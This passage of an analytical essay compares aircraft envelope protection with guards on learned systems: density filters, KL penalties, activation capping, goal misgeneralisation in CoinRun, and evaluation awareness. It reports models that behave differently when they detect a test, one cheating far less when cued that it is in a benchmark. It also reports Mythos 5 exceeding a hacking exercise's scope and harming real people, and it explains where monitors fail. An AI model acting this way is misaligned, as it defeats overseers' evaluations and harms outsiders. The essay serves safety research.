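| Lyapunov density model | Familiar actions remain available forever | Exact density, exact dynamics, fully measured state |
| In-distribution barrier function | None | – |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Few false alarms on familiar trajectories | New trajectories resemble the held-out ones |
| Filter based on prediction error | The error stays within the radius on a certain share of steps | As above |
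| Filters of Mootz and colleagues | At most a 2% chance of accepting a given unsafe action | New unsafe actions resemble the held-out ones, and the backup works |

Only the Lyapunov density model has a guarantee like a reference governor's, and its assumptions are the hardest to meet. Kang and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that allows for errors in the learned networks, but it can weaken quickly. For the insulin task, they used a discount of 0.9 per step, which gives less weight to the distant future. With that discount, a guaranteed density of 1/8 shrinks to about 1/390 after ten steps, even if the networks fit perfectly. Castañeda and colleagues enforce their barrier condition only at the training points, and say that this proves nothing about the states between them.

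The statistical guarantees are easier to obtain but cover less. Seo and colleagues' guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar step for an unfamiliar one, but not how many unfamiliar steps it misses. Cao and Bansal's theorem, with their simulation settings, allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and even that bound holds with only 95% probability. They state that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

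The 2% bound in the maze is an average over all unsafe actions, so a filter can meet it while accepting 15% of pushes into the block. The bound also applies to one action at a time. If one proposed action in six were unsafe, as in the maze data, and errors were independent, a 2% miss rate would give about an 18% chance of accepting at least one unsafe action over 60 actions.

All three statistical guarantees require new data to resemble the held-out data. A filter can break this requirement because, once it starts overriding actions, the system visits states that the held-out data may not contain. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this limitation. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes, although their planner does not push at random.

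Similar methods now exist for robots that learn by imitation. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines a set of states that look familiar to the robot's policy and adds a recovery signal to keep the robot among them. In theory, the robot then always reaches its goal. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) makes a weaker claim about a comparable set, which is approximately invariant only to the extent that a learned value function is accurate.

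### Penalties for language models

Developers of language models face a related problem. After a model has learned to predict text, they often use reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that score well on some measure of reward. The measure is imperfect, and a model trained hard against it may find strange answers that score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for diverging from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, training maximises

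average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward. The trained model keeps the reference model's preferences but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

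Suppose the reference model gives a strange answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward is 5 for that answer and 0 for all others. The trained model gives the strange answer 13% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.5. The penalty is therefore a soft limit that a large enough reward can overcome. Only answers with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model remain impossible.

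The penalty also differs from a flight protection because it shapes the model during training and nothing enforces it afterwards. It compares answers, so it does not check whether a user's prompt resembles anything in the training data.

### When the reference is itself a prediction

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the penalty can fail even as a soft limit. Ideally, developers would penalise divergence from a person they trust, and the penalty would be infinite for any answer that person would never give. In practice, they have only a model trained to imitate people, and a careful imitator rarely assigns any answer zero probability. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an answer the trusted person would never give, a system that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of only β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. An optimiser can therefore exploit the imitator's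 uncertainty. The paper sums up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. Roughly speaking, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. Suppose one of two plausible models gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator would give them 0.2 and 0.1. If either model gave B a probability of zero, the imitator could not choose B. The governor that retains every model that is consistent with its flight data is cautious in the same way.

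The paper proves that, with a sufficiently cautious setting, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the trusted person. The proof assumes that one of the models the imitator considers is true, which nobody can check for human behaviour. The remedy also makes it harder for any policy to come close enough. The pessimistic values in the example add up to only 0.3, so even the closest possible policy has a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. When no policy is close enough, the system has to ask a person for help, and it may keep needing to.

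### Activation capping

A further method acts while the model is running. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer its activations form a list of thousands of numbers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in this space that tracks how far the model is behaving as its usual assistant character rather than as some other persona. Activation capping keeps the model from moving too far along this direction, away from the assistant. If h is the list of activations, v the direction (scaled to length 1) and τ the limit, the method replaces h with

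h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

The product h·v measures the activations' position along the direction. If it is below τ, the method raises it to τ; otherwise the method changes nothing. This is closer to an angle-of-attack limit than the other methods are, because it keeps one measured number within a fixed limit.

To set τ, the researchers measured h·v in 912,000 sample responses, some from the ordinary assistant and some from the model playing other characters. They chose the 25th percentile, which is close to the assistant's own average, because it gave the best balance between safety and capability. This implies that a tighter cap would make the model less capable. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped several at once. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the best range was layers 46 to 53.

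The formula guarantees only that h·v is at least τ at each capped layer. It does not constrain any other direction, and there is no proof that a model with a high h·v behaves well. The same threshold also does not suit all conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that caps calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English cap, the method will keep altering them even when the model is behaving as usual. Airbus varies its angle-of-attack limits with Mach number and flap setting for a similar reason, but it can use flight tests to determine each limit.

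## Does staying in a familiar region keep a learned system's goal right?

Guards based on density, barrier functions or activations keep a learned system near conditions that its developers have seen, but they do not check what goal it pursues there. The room heating described earlier could hold the wrong temperature without breaking any limit, and a learned system can likewise pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Envelope protection might address this by keeping the system away from any situation in which the error would show.

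### The argument from familiarity

Suppose a system does what its designers intended in every situation within some region. It may have learned the intended goal, or another goal that calls for the same actions throughout the region. As long as a guard keeps the system inside the region, the difference doesn't affect what it does. The designers avoid both loss of control and pursuit of a wrong goal, without having to find out which goal the system learned.

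The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to meet. The system must have behaved well across the whole region, including between tested points, and the guard must detect the region's edge. The system's actions must also depend only on the variables that define the region. If they depend on anything else, such as the date or signs that it is being tested, the system can behave differently in two situations that the guard can't distinguish.

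### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the failure that the guard would have to prevent. An agent trained to maximise a reward R misgeneralises its goal if, in a new environment, it still acts capably but appears to maximise a different reward R′, and so earns little of R. This can happen even if the developers rewarded exactly the right thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the developers wanted.

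Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. They argue that this failure may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach much worse states than an incompetent one would reach by accident.

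To tell the two failures apart, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. If the reward is low but p_agt exceeds p_dev, the agent is pursuing some other goal. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The sums quickly become too large to compute in more complex environments.

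### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right and collecting the coin earned exactly the same reward. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

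The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, 3.63 points more than the 55.50% expected if the coin made no difference to it. According to the replication, that gap may reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

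Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic valued reaching the wall. A single trained agent can therefore have two different wrong goals that don't show up in training.

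In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes. When the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was the wrong choice if the designers cared about lines, but the agent could not have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent can learn a proxy goal that doesn't match the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded it only for opening chests, using levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

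### How training changes the outcome

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within one corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the corner region was quite large.

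These results weaken the case that a system in familiar conditions will pursue the right goal. The second CoinRun agent still collects a coin near the left end of the level, almost 80% of the level's length outside the range used in its training. The original agent runs past a coin halfway along, even though that is only 50% of the level's length from where it always found coins in training. The outcome depended on whether training had included cases that separate the coin from the wall, which a measure of distance from the training data does not capture.

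*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives one reason why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs to the wall loses the full reward of 10 in those levels. Its average loss is only 0.1, which training may never correct. Minimax regret training minimises the largest shortfall on any level, which here is 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst shortfall.

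In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than randomising the levels, although they did not always find the minimax solution. They can help only if the level generator can produce a level in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

In the 2023 replication, a second agent kept learning on the test levels without any reward there, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. But an agent that changes in service is harder to validate, because it is no longer the version that was tested.

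### Would a guard have flagged the test levels?

The CoinRun test levels contain the same coins, walls and monsters as the training levels. Only the combination of a coin with a position in the middle of the level is new. A guard that flagged every new combination would do so almost constantly. If a scene had ten features with ten familiar values each, there would be 10 billion combinations, and 200 million training steps could cover at most 2% of them. The guard has to flag the coin's new position without flagging a new arrangement of platforms, which doesn't matter.

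*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several possible triggers for such a guard. One agent was trained with the coin at the end of each level, and a second agent, the expert, was trained with the coin in random places. On 1,000 test levels, the first agent could hand individual steps over to the expert.

Some of the triggers measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the training levels, and a given threshold flagged very nearly the same percentage of steps in testing as in training. By this measure, the test levels as a whole looked about as familiar as the training levels.

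The agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after the mistake. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realised there was no coin there. A simpler explanation is that reaching the wall had always ended the level in training, so the agent had never been at the wall with the level still running. The trigger detected an unfamiliar state only because the wrong goal had already led the agent to it.

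They also tried an anomaly detector on the raw images and on the agent's internal features. The detector worked better on the internal features, but only about as well as asking for help at random at the same overall rate. The uncertainty triggers did significantly worse than random asking, which at least brought in the expert early in the level.

The team trained two help-request triggers on the test levels themselves to see how much better a trigger could be. The one that received raw images fired 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal features fired 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to fire near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The images therefore contained the information the trigger needed, but the agent's features apparently did not, much as the world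 model's encoder in the earlier maze study failed to preserve information about the movable block.

A guard could also check the target a system chooses, as a reference governor checks a command. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planners that propose their own targets and an estimator that can reject bad ones. Much of the work concerns whether the agent can reach a target. Checking whether a target is reachable would not have helped in CoinRun, because the end wall was easy to reach.

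### Four assumptions that aircraft satisfy better

Envelope protection relies on a boundary that engineers know in advance. Test crews find the stall angle by flying past it, and they can rely on the aircraft's behavior to change smoothly between test points. Nobody has a comparable way to find where a learned system's goal goes wrong. That boundary depends on which of many possible goals training produced, and developers usually discover it when they happen to try a situation where those goals lead to different behavior. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, lists among its limitations that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

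The variables that matter must also be measurable. An angle-of-attack vane can freeze, but engineers know which quantity it should measure. In the maze with the yellow gem, a guard would have needed the information that the designers cared about shape, and no sensor could have supplied it.

An aircraft also starts inside its envelope, and it usually leaves because of a command or disturbance whose size engineers can estimate. The CoinRun level with the moved coin is outside the training distribution before the agent acts. Limiting the agent's actions cannot move the coin back to the wall, so the guard has to refuse the task or call for help.

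A learned system's safe fallback is also less certain. Easing the pull on the controls lowers an aircraft's angle of attack whatever the pilot was trying to achieve, but a learned system that stops halfway through a task may leave a patient without insulin or a software system half changed. Returning to familiar actions does not help if they serve the wrong goal, as moving right, the most familiar action, did in CoinRun.

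Flight testing also assumes that a wing stalls at the same angle whether or not a test crew is aboard, which engineers rarely need to state.

### Systems that can detect a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. When it does, its test results don't show users how it behaves without those signs.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In its assessment of the more capable Mythos 5, published the same month, Anthropic reported significant awareness of evaluation that the model did not always put into words. Reading a model's output is therefore not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test.

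The trend continued in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Measurements of the model's internals support the same conclusion. Anthropic's automated audits scored whether a model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because a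 model that recognised every test but behaved the same anyway would still give reliable results. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for that consistency.

A small experiment shows that a good test score can depend on the model recognising the test, and suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If every test carried such a cue and real use did not, tests would understate the newer model's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment tried only one added line in one environment,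 and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

The cause of an apparent improvement can also be disputed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. The cause matters because an improvement from better training could carry over to real use, while one that depends on detecting a test would not.

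### Narrow use, gradual enlargement and handing over

One option is to use the system only for a narrow task. The original CoinRun agent is adequate for levels with the coin at the end, and a few lines of code that read the coin's position could have kept it out of other levels. This restriction works when engineers can list the variables that matter and check them without relying on the learned system. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant that accepts any request in ordinary language.

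Developers can still restrict what such an assistant can affect. In the UK institute's hacking exercise, the open internet connection let the model act outside the intended scope. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests. Cutting the connection limits harm to outsiders whatever goal the model is pursuing, but it doesn't correct the goal.

Developers could also enlarge the tested region gradually, as NASA did with the X-56A. They could move the coin a little further from the wall at each stage, with a person ready to stop the agent, and would probably discover the wrong goal while mistakes still did little harm. Choosing what to vary is difficult. CoinRun's levels already differed widely in layout, but the coin was always by the wall. If the system can recognise tests, developers also need to observe it in supervised real work. Each new model needs its own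 gradual expansion of the tested region, since the *Risk Report* acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The system could also hand over to a person at the boundary. Trinh and colleagues found that expert help improved results even when the agent asked for it very rarely. They left the cost of the expert's time out of the reward because it varies so much between applications, and instead compared triggers at equal rates of asking for help. Timing is a bigger problem, because a system that has already sent a payment or deleted a file may be unable to undo it, whereas an agent that asks for help at the wall can sometimes still go back for the coin. The person also has to understand a situation that someone else's actions created, as the captain of Air France 447 had to when he returned to the cockpit.

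Another AI model can act as the fallback. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 respond instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. These safeguards aim to prevent misuse by people, so they are little evidence about the model's own goals. But the arrangement resembles the switch to a backup controller, and the same method could pass unfamiliar tasks to a model with a longer record.

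### What staying inside would cost

Any boundary also blocks some legitimate work. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 stopped about 55% fewer requests in early use than those on its predecessor, although Anthropic considers the two sets equally robust. If they are, the earlier safeguards stopped many requests without making the model safer.

Keeping advanced models within a boundary around past data would sacrifice far more, because much of their value lies outside it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. One of the physics problems involved a calculation that researchers had left unfinished in 2003 because it was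 too laborious, and a guard that accepted only familiar problems would have blocked it.

Less is lost if the boundary limits the model's actions but still lets it work on new problems. A model can search for a proof with access only to a proof checker, which will reject a wrong proof whatever the model's goal. Software migration is harder to confine. Engineers can test the new code in isolation, but it is useful only once it runs in service, where conditions may combine in ways that no test covered.
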